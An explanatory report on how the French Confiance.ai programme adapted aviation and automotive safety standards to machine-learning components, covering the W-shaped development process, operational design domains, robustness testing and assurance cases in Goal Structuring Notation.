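# Confiance.ai's adaptation of safety-critical assurance practice to machine learning

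## Why do DO-178C, ISO 26262 and SOTIF not fit machine learning as they stand?

Confiance.ai was a French industrial research programme that ran from 2021 to September 2024. Its members wanted to build machine-learning (ML) components, whose behaviour comes from data and not from rules that programmers write, into aircraft, cars and other systems whose failure can kill people. IRT SystemX's *Confiance.ai reveals its tool-based methods* (2024) lists thirteen founding members: the companies Air Liquide, Airbus, Atos, Naval Group, Renault Group, Safran, Sopra Steria, Thales and Valeo, and the research institutes CEA, Inria, IRT Saint Exupéry and IRT SystemX. IRT SystemX led the programme, which had a budget of €45 million, with funding from France 2030, a state investment plan. The programme's white paper, *Towards the engineering of trustworthy AI applications for critical systems* (2024),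 describes it as the technological pillar of a state "Grand Défi" (grand challenge) on securing and certifying AI-based systems. The other two pillars covered standards and the evaluation of applications. One of the programme's seven research areas was verification and certification.

To get software approved for an aircraft, the manufacturer must show an authority how its engineers developed and checked it, as good trial results are not enough. Carmakers follow comparable rules. DO-178C (ED-12C in its European edition) is the guidance authorities use to approve software on civil aircraft. ISO 26262 is the road-vehicle standard for functional safety, which concerns hazards caused by malfunctions. SOTIF, or safety of the intended functionality (ISO 21448), covers hazards that arise in a road vehicle when the function is inadequate even though nothing has broken. DO-178C and ISO 26262 both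 assume that people specify a behaviour before they write the code. SOTIF depends much less on that order of work, so it fits machine learning better.

### The V-cycle

Engineers in both industries work along a V-cycle. They start at the top left of the V by defining what the whole system must do, break that down into requirements for subsystems and then for individual pieces of software and hardware, and write the code at the bottom. They then move up the right side, testing each piece, then the assembled subsystems, then the complete system, each against the requirements at the same level on the left.

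*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021) describes the steps that precede software development in aviation. Engineers define the aircraft's functions, allocate them to systems, and carry out a Functional Hazard Assessment, which rates the severity of losing each function from "no safety effect" to "catastrophic". The rating, together with any backup in the system's architecture, determines a development assurance level from E (the lightest) to A (the strictest).

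All of this works only if engineers can write, at every level, a requirement precise enough to test against. They can do that for a fuel gauge, but they can't specify what a pedestrian looks like in an array of pixels, which is usually why they turned to ML.

### DO-178C: requirements, traceability and coverage

Under DO-178C, developers link every requirement to the lines of code that implement it, the test cases that check those lines, and the test results (*Formal and Practical Elements*, 2023). They can then find functions that are missing because a requirement was never implemented, as well as code in the aircraft that no requirement calls for.

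Developers also measure structural coverage, the share of the code that their tests have run. Assurance level D has no structural coverage requirement. At level C, the tests must execute every statement. At level B, they must also drive every decision to each of its outcomes, and at level A, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose a program sounds an alarm when the aircraft is low and the landing gear is up. If no test combines the two conditions, the alarm line never runs during testing, and developers can see the gap in the coverage figures.

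The first difficulty with an ML component is specifying its requirements. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers at Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, attribute this in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* to the fact that the intended behaviour emerges from training, not from "shall" statements. A team can still write the top-level requirement for a pedestrian detector, which is to find a person at a given distance, in given light, with a given hit rate. It cannot write the next, more detailed layer of requirements. Labelled images supply that detail by example, so they serve as part of the specification. If the images include hardly anyone in a wheelchair, the specification has a gap that no reviewer will find by reading the requirements document.

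Neural networks also lack traceability to requirements. Terrier, a programme director at CEA's digital-systems institute, argued in *No Trust without regulation!* (2023) that engineers can justify any value in a conventional program by the requirement that produced it. They generally cannot do this for values in a neural network, he argued, partly because the development process leaves no usable trail and partly because the function has only a loose formal description. Large models are even harder to trace. *Formal and Practical Elements* points to models with millions of parameters, different subsets of which become active for different inputs, so nobody can follow one parameter's effect through to the output. The check for unwanted code also fails, because an auditor cannot pick out the weights that serve no requirement and order their removal.

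Coverage fails in a less obvious way, and a little mathematics helps. A typical layer of a neural network computes

y = max(0, Wx + b)

where x is the layer's input, W and b hold the numbers that training has set, and the maximum applies to each entry separately. The code for this is a short loop of multiplications and additions. It runs from its first line to its last whether the picture shows a child or an empty road. One test case can therefore yield 100% coverage, as Bezzecchi and colleagues point out. In ordinary software an unexecuted branch marks a behaviour that nobody has tested. In a network the different behaviours lie in W, which source-code coverage does not measure. The steps from level C to level A lose most of their value too, since a developer who meets the strictest coverage criterion on a network has learned hardly more than one who meets the mildest.

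A model may also change when developers convert it from the powerful computers used for training to a small processor on the aircraft. Terrier asks how engineers could check that the optimised version still conforms to the version they verified. That question is one reason for the W-shaped process, which adds a second V for the ML work.

DO-178C still applies to the last stage of development. Once developers have trained and frozen a model, it runs on the aircraft as ordinary software, and the committee writing aviation's ML standard has left DO-178C unchanged for that stage. There is also a precedent for approval under existing rules. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe how Collins Aerospace took a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The company submitted a description of the network and its operational design domain (the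 stated conditions in which it is meant to work), an account of the training data and procedure, and test results. The FAA then agreed a means of compliance and recorded it in an Issue Paper, its instrument for novel cases.

The case was deliberately chosen to be favourable. The pilot makes the decision, the function is at level D, where structural coverage does not apply, and the network replaced a conventional algorithm, which presumably gave the engineers reference answers to compare it with. Terrier makes a related point about ACAS-Xu, an aircraft anti-collision system often used as a test case in research. It has a mathematical specification, so formal methods (techniques that prove properties of a program instead of sampling its behaviour) can in principle check a network against it, although the number of combinations means the proofs require a lot of computation. DO-178C therefore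 fits less well as the task becomes harder for an engineer to specify, and recognising objects in camera images is very hard to specify.

### ISO 26262: a hazard without a malfunction

No authority certifies individual pieces of car equipment. A new vehicle model must meet national and international rules, and manufacturers also adopt ISO 26262 voluntarily, as Delseny and colleagues explain.

Work under the standard begins with a hazard analysis. Engineers list the ways an electrical or electronic function could misbehave, then rate each resulting hazard by the severity of the harm, how often the vehicle is in the relevant situation, and how well the driver could control the outcome. The ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level from A to D, with D the strictest, the reverse of the aviation scale. The engineers then guard against random hardware failures, such as a worn-out memory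 cell, and systematic failures in hardware or software, such as a design mistake that shows up every time the same conditions recur.

For software, ISO 26262 relies on much the same practices as DO-178C, with layered requirements, traceability and several levels of testing, so the same objections apply. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) assesses those software process requirements and how one might adapt them for ML.

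A machine learning system can also cause harm without malfunctioning. Suppose a car's camera is clean, its processor works and its software executes the trained network exactly as the developers delivered it. A pedestrian in an unusual coat steps out at dusk, the network outputs "no pedestrian", and the car hits the pedestrian even though no component has failed. Delseny and colleagues describe the general case as a function whose intention "is not achieved in some conditions". They conclude that applying ISO 26262 cannot mitigate this problem, because the standard concentrates on failures and their consequences.

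Thin training data are sometimes a design mistake, and so a systematic failure of the kind ISO 26262 already covers. But to call something a mistake, one needs a specification that it violates, and the only testable specification for such a detector is statistical. A detector that must find 99.9% of pedestrians can meet that requirement and still miss one in a thousand, so a miss can lead to an accident without violating the specification.

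### SOTIF: a better fit, with an open end

The need for a different approach became clear during the revision of ISO 26262 between 2016 and 2018, and a separate working group wrote SOTIF in response. Engineers who follow SOTIF sort driving scenarios by whether the vehicle behaves safely in them and whether the engineers know about them in advance. Driving in low sun is a known unsafe scenario if the team has already seen the detector fail in it. Meeting a pedestrian whom the detector misses because of an unusual coat is an unknown unsafe scenario until somebody finds the problem. The engineers try to shrink both unsafe groups through repeated analysis, testing and redesign, while keeping the function available often enough to be useful.

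SOTIF suits ML because it assumes that a function has limits. Delseny and colleagues quote it as including "functions that use Machine Learning", and they stress that it permits situations for which the training data contain no example, provided the developers work to reduce them and their effect on safety. Under SOTIF, developers do not have to treat a missed pedestrian as a component failure. They look for the condition that triggered the miss, then retrain the model, add a sensor or narrow the conditions of use.

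SOTIF also includes a way to estimate how much testing is enough. In its example of automatic emergency braking, as Delseny and colleagues describe it, field data give the rate of rear-end collisions among cars without the system. The hazardous event that the new system might cause must be rarer than that, and engineers use this ceiling to work out how many kilometres of driving data they need. Under the standard statistical model, in which events occur independently at a rate of λ per kilometre, the chance of seeing none in n kilometres is e^(−λn). To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below λ, testers need about 3/λ kilometres without an event. For an illustrative ceiling of one event in ten million kilometres, that is about 30 million kilometres.

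Those kilometres are evidence about one version of the model, and only if the roads and weather resemble those of its future use. Retraining changes the weights, so the developers then have to argue that the old evidence still holds or collect more. They also cannot easily tell how much of the space of possible situations they have sampled. Terrier calls testing unsatisfactory for AI-based systems because this space is enormous and engineers have trouble defining what it would mean to cover it.

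SOTIF's stopping rule also depends on judgment. Developers must reduce unknown unsafe scenarios "as much as possible with an acceptable level of effort", and the rounds of work end when someone decides the remaining risk is acceptable. SOTIF manages the consequences of losing the link between a requirement and a weight, but doesn't restore that link. Because SOTIF supplements ISO 26262, a carmaker still has to satisfy the older standard for everything that can break.

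### ED-324/ARP6983 and ISO/PAS 8800

In 2019, EUROCAE, the European body for aviation equipment standards, and its American counterpart, SAE International, set up a joint committee to begin work on a dedicated aviation standard for AI. The committee first wrote a gap analysis, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, on how and why applicants cannot reliably use the existing standards for AI. Its main project is a document that EUROCAE numbers ED-324 and SAE numbers ARP6983 (AS6983 in early drafts).

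SAE International and EUROCAE's draft *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) leaves DO-178C in place and adds a process between the existing system-level standards and the existing software and hardware standards. It introduces an "ML constituent", one or more models together with the data processing they need, which engineers treat as a single entity for assurance. The first issue covers only models that learn from labelled examples before entering service and stay fixed afterwards, and only up to level C. Developers therefore cannot use it for components that the hazard assessment puts at level A or B, the levels for functions whose loss would be most dangerous. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee has not reached agreement on those two levels.

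The FAA objects that the draft focuses on the development process when it should evaluate the finished model. It wants applicants to set requirements for measurable properties, such as expected error, sensitivity to small input changes and completeness of the data, and then show that the deployed system meets them. DO-178C relies heavily on a disciplined development process, but that is a weaker basis for assurance when the decisive design step is an optimisation run that no engineer can read line by line. However, measurements of a finished model are only as good as the data behind them, and judging that data requires examining the process again.

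The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has worried more about time, with good reason, as the document aircraft makers are waiting for has been delayed repeatedly. In August 2025, the committee had about 1,800 comments from SAE's first ballot to work through and planned to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gave the third quarter of 2026. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) records that the document was still a draft on 2 October 2026. Late that month, more than seven years after the committee's creation, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026.

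EASA's first regulatory proposal on AI, from November 2025, refers to the ED-324 draft. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not published its responses as of September, according to Ryan (2026) in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. EASA (2026) has also released a new issue of its AI concept paper for comment, which covers reinforcement learning and systems that may run with no human present. Both topics are outside the scope of the first issue of ED-324 or at the edge of it.

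Road vehicles got AI guidance earlier, in December 2024, when ISO published ISO/PAS 8800 on integrating AI safely. The engineering-software vendor Ansys describes it as a complement to ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, so carmakers now work with three documents instead of one. A PAS, or publicly available specification, has a lower standing than a full international standard.

### What Confiance.ai did about the standards

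Confiance.ai set out to write the working instructions that standards leave out, not a replacement standard. In a 2024 paper from inside the programme, *MBSE to Support Engineering of Trustworthy AI-Based Critical Systems*, Awadid, Robert and Langlois complained that engineers had no detailed step-by-step guide for developing a critical system with ML in it. They gave two reasons: systems engineers and ML engineers come from separate, weakly connected cultures, and nobody had formally described the ML processes, partly because the technology kept changing.

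Awadid and colleagues based the overall structure of their method on drafts of two standards, AS6983 and ISO/IEC 5338. The latter extends the general standards for system and software life cycles to AI and was published in final form in December 2023. The team expected that following the drafts would make their method consistent with the future standards "by construction". They also found the drafts too generic to guide engineers' daily work, so they added detail by interviewing the programme's researchers and collecting the methods that seemed mature enough.

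Confiance.ai's decision to rely on AS6983 was reasonable, but it has become dated. SAE's first ballot on this aviation standard closed in April 2025, seven months after the programme ended, and the committee has been revising the draft since. ISO/PAS 8800 also came out too late for the programme to build on its final version. A company using the Confiance.ai method today would have to check it against both documents.

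The programme's public record contains little about DO-178C, ISO 26262 and SOTIF themselves. The white paper's abstract mentions the EU's AI Act but none of these three. Awadid and colleagues refer only in general terms to "domain-specific standards". IRT Saint Exupéry's *Confiance.AI Project* comes closest to a position. It gives the fact that trust in AI cannot rest solely on established practice and standards as a reason for using assurance cases, which are structured arguments with supporting evidence.

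The detailed criticism came from a white paper that Delseny and colleagues wrote for DEEL, a separate French-Canadian research programme on dependable learning. Their working group included people from Airbus, Renault, Safran, Thales and IRT Saint Exupéry, all founding members of Confiance.ai. Thales (2026) notes that it and Airbus jointly chair the EUROCAE group developing the new aviation standard, ED-324, so any influence Confiance.ai has had on the standard may have come through people more than through publications.

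## How does the W-shaped process change the V-cycle?

Confiance.ai took its W-shaped process from aviation. EASA developed it with Daedalean, a Zurich start-up working on autonomous flight, in a ten-month project that ended in March 2020 with a public report, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks*. Their test case was a network that uses a camera to guide a landing aircraft. A second project, described in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), looked at how to move a trained network onto aircraft hardware. The W shape is older than EASA's work. *Formulating an Engineering Framework for Future AI Certification in Aviation* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2025) traces it to software testers who drew a W some twenty years earlier to show that testing should start alongside development instead of after it.

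In Confiance.ai's process, as Awadid and colleagues describe it, the whole system still follows the ordinary V, and only the ML model follows the W. EASA's *MLEAP Final Report* has a similar diagram, in which the W overlaps the V-cycle and a dashed line separates the system level from the AI level. An engineer who designs a car's brakes therefore works as before. On the left side of the V, the system team specifies a pedestrian detector and passes the specification to the ML team. On the right side, the system team tests the finished detector with the rest of the car.

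In a V-cycle, the lowest point is the code. In a W, engineers first go down to a trained model, come up by verifying that model, then go down again to build the software and hardware that will run it. *On Assessing ML Model Robustness* (Awadid and Robert, 2024) identifies the model verification in the middle of the W as the critical step.

The W-shaped process also avoids part of the difficulty with DO-178C, because a trained network is an exact mathematical function that programmers can implement and test their work against. The first V has to address whether it is the right function.

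### The first V: from requirements to a verified model

The first V takes place on a development platform, such as a computing cluster or a secured part of a cloud. Thales' *End-to-End Trustworthy AI Engineering Lifecycle for Critical Systems* describes the steps. Its W diagram comes from the Body of Knowledge, the website where Confiance.ai published its full method.

The ML team begins by turning the system requirements into requirements for the model and for the data. *Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities* (Mattioli, Delaborde et al., 2022), a paper from the programme's first year, describes this step. Each requirement that the system team allocates to the ML component must lead to a model requirement, a data requirement or both. Model requirements set numerical performance targets with tolerances and state how the model should respond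 to disturbed inputs. For the pedestrian detector, a model requirement might be to find 99% of pedestrians within 40 metres in daylight, and a matching data requirement might be to include wheelchair users at every distance up to 40 metres.

The team then describes the operational design domain (ODD) of the model and uses it to specify the data. Mattioli and colleagues give every data sample human-readable attributes, such as weather or time of day, so that engineers can look for missing conditions. The team divides the labelled data into a training set and a validation set for choosing settings such as the number of layers, and reserves a test set for the final check. Cima and colleagues warn that trying several models on the test set needs careful control. If a team tests twenty models and keeps the one with the highest score, that score is partly due to luck.

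Engineers then design and train the model, usually over many rounds. They may also shrink it at this stage by removing weights (pruning) or storing them with fewer digits (quantisation). If the shrinking requires more training, Cima and colleagues recommend doing it here, because later changes can alter the model's behaviour considerably.

To verify the trained model, engineers measure its performance on the test set, examine its failures, and check its robustness and how well the tests cover the ODD. If the model falls short, they go back to the training, the data or the requirements. EASA's version of the W adds an independent check, near the end of the whole process, that the teams used the data correctly throughout.

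### The second V: the same model on different hardware

The model that passes these checks is not yet running on the hardware it will be used on. Cima and colleagues estimate that a network detecting objects in six 12-megapixel images a second needs on the order of ten trillion operations per second and can have 100 million parameters. In 2020 and 2021, when they did the work, the ordinary processors that came with certification evidence were too slow for this. Graphics chips were fast enough but hard to certify, because their makers kept the designs secret. A manufacturer may therefore need a specialised chip, and engineers have to convert the model to run on it.

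Conversion can change the answers. Two software libraries may treat the edge of an image differently, and adding the same numbers in another order produces different rounding errors. Quantisation changes more. A common method replaces each number x with the integer

Q(x) = round(x/s) − z, where s = (β − α)/(2ⁿ − 1)

Here α and β are the ends of the range of values, n is the number of bits, and z shifts the result to fit the integer range. With 8 bits and weights between −1 and 1, s is 2/255, or about 0.0078, so rounding changes a weight by up to 0.004. Small changes to millions of weights can together make the network classify a barely detectable pedestrian as background.

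Ideally, engineers would prove that the converted model g gives the same output as the original f for every input. Every property they had verified in the first V would then carry over. A weaker result, that g(x) stays within a small distance ε of f(x) for every x, would preserve some of those properties with a wider margin of error. Cima and colleagues also consider proving that g is close to f on average. They expect all three to be hard to prove when both the software and the hardware change, so they suggest verifying the important properties again on the target hardware.

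Thales builds its second V around that idea. Engineers rerun the test sets from the first V and add cases that measure worst-case execution time, delay, memory use and power consumption. Suppose a detector scores 96% on the cluster and 91% on the car's chip with the same images. The five-point drop must come from conversion or implementation. The second verification also detects a model that gives the right answer too late to brake, or one that needs more memory than the chip has. It can't detect a gap in the data, because both rounds use the same test images. The rerun may also be slow, since flight and vehicle hardware is built for a live camera feed, not a large archive.

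Ordinary software and hardware standards apply in this half of the W. One of them, DO-178C, requires developers to qualify a tool when it replaces or automates part of their process and nobody verifies its output. This rule can apply to training software, but Cima and colleagues doubt that a typical training environment could meet the strictest requirements. Extensive tests of the finished model might persuade the authorities to demand less of the tool.

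### Defining the operational design domain

Both Vs depend on the ODD, because test results apply only to the conditions tested. The ODD concept comes from self-driving cars. Automotive engineers had usually described a function through use cases, such as parking or changing lanes, while an ODD describes the surroundings in which the function must work.

*Defining operational design domain for autonomous systems* (Adedjouma, Botella and colleagues, 2024) explains why other industries had trouble adopting the concept. It was designed for cars, using details such as road types and lane markings that don't help a shipbuilder, and it came with little guidance on the systems engineering needed to define a domain. Adedjouma and colleagues propose a definition for any industry that builds on established systems frameworks and centres on risk.

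A risk-based team working on a hypothetical ship's camera that looks for small boats might ask which conditions make a missed boat more likely or more dangerous. Waves can hide a low hull and a fast ship needs more room to turn, so sea state and speed would belong in the ODD, but the colour of the ship's own deck probably wouldn't. Adedjouma and colleagues apply their method to a maritime case, which is good evidence that it works outside road driving, but one case is weak support for a definition meant to fit every industry.

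Christensen and colleagues point out that SAE and ISO use "ODD" for the conditions of the complete driving system, whereas in aviation, EASA uses it for the conditions of the ML part alone. EASA's ODD can be wider than the conditions in which the aircraft will operate. For example, a team might train a landing system intended for 5 kilometres of visibility on images with only 4 kilometres, so that real flights stay well inside the range of the data.

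A more basic objection is that engineers write an ODD in human terms, such as "light rain" or "dusk", while a neural network receives pixels. Two photographs may match on every attribute in the specification but differ in sensor noise or a smear on the lens, and the network may respond strongly to that difference. Conversely, two kinds of weather that look distinct to a person may make no difference to the output. Carefully covering the named conditions therefore does not guarantee coverage of the input variations that affect the model's output.

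Researchers have tried working from the data instead. Pai and Escorihuela (2023), in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, define an ODD for aircraft by the parameters of the data rather than by driving-style scenarios. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) derives the domain from data and measures how far it differs from an ODD that engineers specified separately. Engineers at Thales both refine the system's operating conditions into an ODD for the model and analyse the data to see what they contain. This should expose some mismatches, but analysing the data can't reveal inputs that nobody has collected.

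Even when conditions are described in human terms, full coverage is impractical. Ten conditions with five possible values each give 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, combinations. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) refers to pairwise coverage, in which every pair of values from different conditions must occur together at least once. This reduces the requirement to 1,125 pairs of values, 25 for each of the 45 pairs of conditions. However, pairwise coverage can miss a failure that requires three conditions at once, such as rain, low sun and a dark coat.

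The data should also reflect how often each condition occurs in use. Delseny and colleagues thought achieving this was uncertain at best and sometimes impossible. They discussed requiring it only of the test set, an option on which their working group disagreed sharply.

### One activity in full: the robustness test

Confiance.ai's published method consists mostly of process diagrams, so an example helps show what an engineer would actually do. Awadid and Robert describe a test of robustness, which is a model's ability to keep its output or performance within set limits when its input is disturbed. The test is part of evaluating the trained model, at the end of the first V.

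The test needs a requirement that sets numerical values for the strength of the disturbance and the largest change in the model's behaviour that the team will tolerate. The engineer then collects other information, such as the task, the type of data and the kind of disturbance, and chooses one of the programme's tools. These tools can imitate physical faults, such as blur from a vibrating camera or missing lines from a failing sensor. One generates adversarial attacks, which are small changes calculated to make the model fail.

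The tool applies the disturbance to the test set, runs the model, and measures its performance. The engineer compares the result with the model's performance on the undisturbed test set.

Take an image classifier with invented numbers. It is 96% accurate on clean images, and the requirement permits a drop of 3 points, so accuracy must stay at 93% or above. What happens next depends on the size of the drop:

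- Under mild blur the accuracy is 94%. The drop is 2 points, which is within the limit. If mild blur is the level in the requirement, the model meets it and the engineer reports that.
- Under stronger blur the accuracy is 92.5%. The drop of 3.5 points is slightly over the limit, so the engineer reduces the blur and repeats the test until the drop is small enough.
- Under very heavy blur the accuracy is 70%. A drop of 26 points is far over the limit, and the engineer stops and reports the failure, as further tests at that point would be a waste of time.

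A model that had to withstand the stronger blur still falls short if it works only at a reduced level. By reducing the blur, the team learns how much the model can take, and must then improve the model, fit a steadier camera or narrow the ODD. Awadid and Robert also offer a more thorough version, in which the engineer ignores the limit and keeps testing weaker disturbances until they approach zero. This produces a curve of performance against disturbance, which is more useful to a safety engineer than a single pass or fail.

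Awadid and Robert do not give a number for the boundary between "slightly" and "significantly" over the limit, so the engineer has to judge it. The size of the test set also matters. With 1,000 images, the standard error of a measured accuracy of 92.5% is about 0.8 points, so the half-point excess in the example could easily be chance. With 10,000 images, the standard error falls to about 0.26 points, and the excess is less likely to be chance. An average can also hide errors concentrated in one kind of case. A 2-point drop is acceptable under the invented requirement even if every new error involves a pedestrian at night, unless the team has set separate limits for the cases that matter most.

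### Why testing comes before formal verification

The test covers only the disturbed images that the engineer has generated. Formal verification aims higher. For an image x and a limit ε, it tries to prove that

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

where f is the model's decision and ‖x′ − x‖ measures the size of the change to the image. A successful proof covers every change within the limit, including those that no tester would think of.

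Awadid and colleagues recommend testing first and attempting a proof only after the tests have given satisfactory results, because formal verification is resource-intensive. A single failed test is enough to disprove robustness, so it is sensible not to attempt a proof on a model that already fails on ordinary blur.

A proof may also be infeasible. Awadid and Robert note that the model may be too complex or lack a formal specification, the available tools may not support its type, or the inputs may have too many dimensions. The system's assessors must also be willing to accept a formal proof as evidence. These obstacles are worst for large vision models, the models for which engineers would most like a proof. Statistical methods offer a compromise by estimating the probability that a change within the limit alters the decision.

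A proof also has limits. It covers only the neighbourhood of particular images, not every image the camera might record. It also shows only that the decision stays the same, not that it is correct, so a network that calls a pedestrian a lamp post under every small disturbance still satisfies the formula.

### Can anyone check EASA's objectives?

The W-shaped process sets out when engineers should verify a model, but some of the properties may be impossible to verify. EASA's learning-assurance objectives list what an applicant should show during the process. De Grancey, Gerchinovitz and colleagues (2024) tried these objectives on a real task in *On the Feasibility of EASA Learning Assurance Objectives for Machine Learning Components*. According to the DLR paper by Christensen and colleagues, they found that some of the objectives can only be checked empirically and others cannot be checked.

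They deliberately chose an easy task, which was to train a neural network to imitate a standard mathematical model of the Earth's magnetic field. The original model always provides the right answer to check against, whereas a pedestrian detector has no such reference. They still ran into ambiguous definitions, prohibitive computing requirements and very limited theoretical guarantees. Several of them had also worked on the DEEL white paper with Delseny, so they are critics who want certification to succeed.

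One of EASA's objectives shows the difficulty. It calls for a numerical bound on how much worse a model may do on new data than on its training data. A classical bound, which Cima and colleagues quote, holds with probability 1 − δ:

gap ≤ √[(d · ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N]

N is the number of training examples and d measures how flexible the model is. For a network with 100 million weights, d is probably higher than 100 million. Even if d were only 100 million, the bound with a billion training images would be about 0.55. This would guarantee only that the error rate on new images is at most 55 percentage points higher than in training, which is useless for a safety argument.

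EASA concedes in its guidance that such bounds are usually too loose for large networks, as *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) notes. In its proposed new issue of the guidance, the agency splits the objective into one part to be met before training and another to be met after it. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* meets the second part by checking every point of a discretised input space. This is feasible when the input is a few numbers, but not when it comes from a camera, because even a greyscale image of ten by ten pixels has about 10²⁴¹ possible versions.

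For a camera, the W-shaped process can provide at best a well-organised empirical check, not a proof. Suppose the team evaluates a finished model once, on 10,000 test images that it has not used before. A standard statistical bound (Hoeffding's inequality) then puts the measured error rate within about 1.4 points of the true one, with 95% confidence, however large the network is, which is far better than 55 points. The bound holds only if the test images are an independent sample of the conditions the system will meet, so it depends on the ODD and is subject to the same doubts about representative data. The W-shaped process has fixed points at which the team sets the limit, measures the result and measures it again on the target hardware.

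Christensen and colleagues criticize EASA's W-shaped process for ending before the system enters service. They propose adding an operations phase in which developers use flight data to produce new versions of the model. For safety-critical functions, each new version would have to be certified again. Confiance.ai had already extended its method beyond the W to cover operation.

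## How does an assurance case argue that a trained model is robust?

A team that has worked through the W-shaped process has test scores, failure analyses, records about its data and perhaps a few proofs. Somebody still has to decide whether this evidence is enough to put the detector in a car. Confiance.ai wanted engineers to write an assurance case, which sets out the reasoning from the evidence to the claim, so that an assessor could question every step.

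### Why the programme wanted an explicit argument

Safety standards mostly record what has worked before. *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015) traces the practice to nineteenth-century steam boilers. Engineers investigated explosions, and professional societies turned the lessons into codes. British boiler explosions fell from 561 in the ten years to 1875 to 317 in the ten years to 1895, although factories ran boilers at much higher pressures.

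DO-178C has a similar basis. It sets 71 objectives for the most critical software, and in 2015 Rushby knew of no serious airliner incident that investigators had traced to faulty software, although they had traced some to faulty requirements. A manufacturer may propose other methods if it can justify them, but Rushby notes that this is hard because DO-178C doesn't explain why meeting its own objectives makes software safe. A team with a neural network has to provide this kind of justification, with hardly any service history to support it.

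In *Justifying trust in AI/ML system using Engineering Models and Assurance Cases*, a talk from the programme's first full year, Adeljouma, Chenevier and colleagues (2022) gave a more practical reason. Engineers had many new techniques to choose from and needed help matching them to actual risks. In *Assurance Cases to face the complexity of ML-based systems verification*, Mussot, Jenn and colleagues (2024) see the gap in the standards as an opportunity to link engineering activities, desired properties and the evidence for those properties more formally.

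The programme's industrial members were already familiar with assurance cases. ISO 26262 recommends them, according to Obeo's *Modeling Verification & Validation requirements in Capella using Assurance Cases*, and regulators of nuclear power and air-traffic control ask for safety cases.

### Goal Structuring Notation

Confiance.ai drew its arguments in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a diagram language whose reference definition is the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021). A small argument about the pedestrian detector could use these elements:

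- A goal is a claim, such as "the detector finds pedestrians within 40 metres whenever the car relies on it".
- A context pins down the terms, here with the document that defines "finds" and gives the required hit rate.
- A strategy explains how the goal breaks down. The team argues about daylight and dusk separately, which produces two sub-goals.
- An assumption is something the team takes as given. In this case, the car never relies on the detector at night.
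- A solution is a piece of evidence at the bottom of the diagram, such as the test report for dusk.

GSN also has a justification element, in which the team explains why a strategy is reasonable.

If this assumption is wrong and the car does rely on the detector at night, the top goal can still be false even when both test reports are accurate. Rushby makes the same point about an aircraft part that engineers have shown to be safe in the air, on the ground and in transition between the two. The conclusion that the part is safe follows only if the aircraft has no other mode.

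An assurance case built on test results does not prove that the model is robust. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) records how the claims and evidence connect, but gives no rule for working out how much confidence to place in the top goal.

Engineers can also store an argument as a pattern, with placeholders for the details of a particular system and branches for alternative approaches. Patterns save work and spread good practice, but *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) warns that reusing an argument inappropriately can be dangerous. For example, a pattern for a camera pointed at runways may contain assumptions that are false on a city street.

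### From an engineering item to a list of tasks

Jenn, Mussot and their colleagues built a library of such patterns and a six-step procedure for using it:

1. Pick an engineering item, meaning something that one activity produces and another uses. It might be a data set, a requirement or the trained model.
2. Pick a property that the item should have, such as robustness.
3. Take the generic argument for that property from the library.
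4. Adapt it to the project by filling in the placeholders and choosing among the branches.
5. Identify the evidence that the chosen branches require.
6. Update the engineering workflow with the activities that will produce this evidence.

The last step distinguishes the procedure from ordinary report writing because the argument determines the tests. If the argument requires a measurement that engineers can only take during training, the team finds out before training starts. A team that starts its argument after testing has to rely on the evidence it already has.

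Adeljouma and colleagues also had engineers ask how each activity could fail. For example, people who label images might draw a box around a pedestrian's torso and leave out the legs. The team would then want a claim about label accuracy and a check to support it.

### "The trained ML model is robust"

The robustness pattern starts from this goal, which is too vague to support with evidence. The engineer makes it precise in stages.

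The engineer first chooses the criterion, which is what must stay the same when the input changes. This could be accuracy over a whole test set, which Awadid and Robert measure in their robustness test, or the decision on each individual image, which is a much stricter requirement.

The engineer then picks a norm, which is a way of measuring the size of a change. If dᵢ is the change to pixel i, the two norms in the pattern are

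L2: √(d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²)

L∞: the largest |dᵢ|

The choice of norm can change which of two disturbances counts as larger. Suppose a greyscale image has a million pixels, each on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). If faint haze brightens every pixel by 0.01, the change has size 10 in L2 but only 0.01 in L∞. If one broken pixel goes from black to white, the change has size 1 in both norms, so it is smaller than the haze in L2 but larger in L∞. An engineer worried about slight noise across the whole sensor might prefer L∞, which limits each pixel separately.

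With a norm and a limit ε, the engineer can state local robustness, which means that no change up to size ε alters the decision on a given image. Formal verification tries to prove this property. The pattern then splits into two branches, because a team can argue for local robustness "by design" or "by verification".

Lipschitz training is an example of the design branch. Suppose the network gives each image a score s(x), and a positive score means "pedestrian". The engineers train it in a way that guarantees

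|s(x′) − s(x)| ≤ L · ‖x′ − x‖

for all pairs of images, where L is a constant they have chosen. The score then cannot change faster than L allows. If an image scores 2 and L is 1, any change that flips the decision must have a size of at least 2. More generally, the decision is safe against every change smaller than |s(x)|/L. Because the inequality covers all possible images, engineers can calculate this distance for a new image on the road as well as for those in the test set. The price is a less flexible network. If L is small, two similar images must get similar scores, even when one contains a half-hidden child and the other doesn't.

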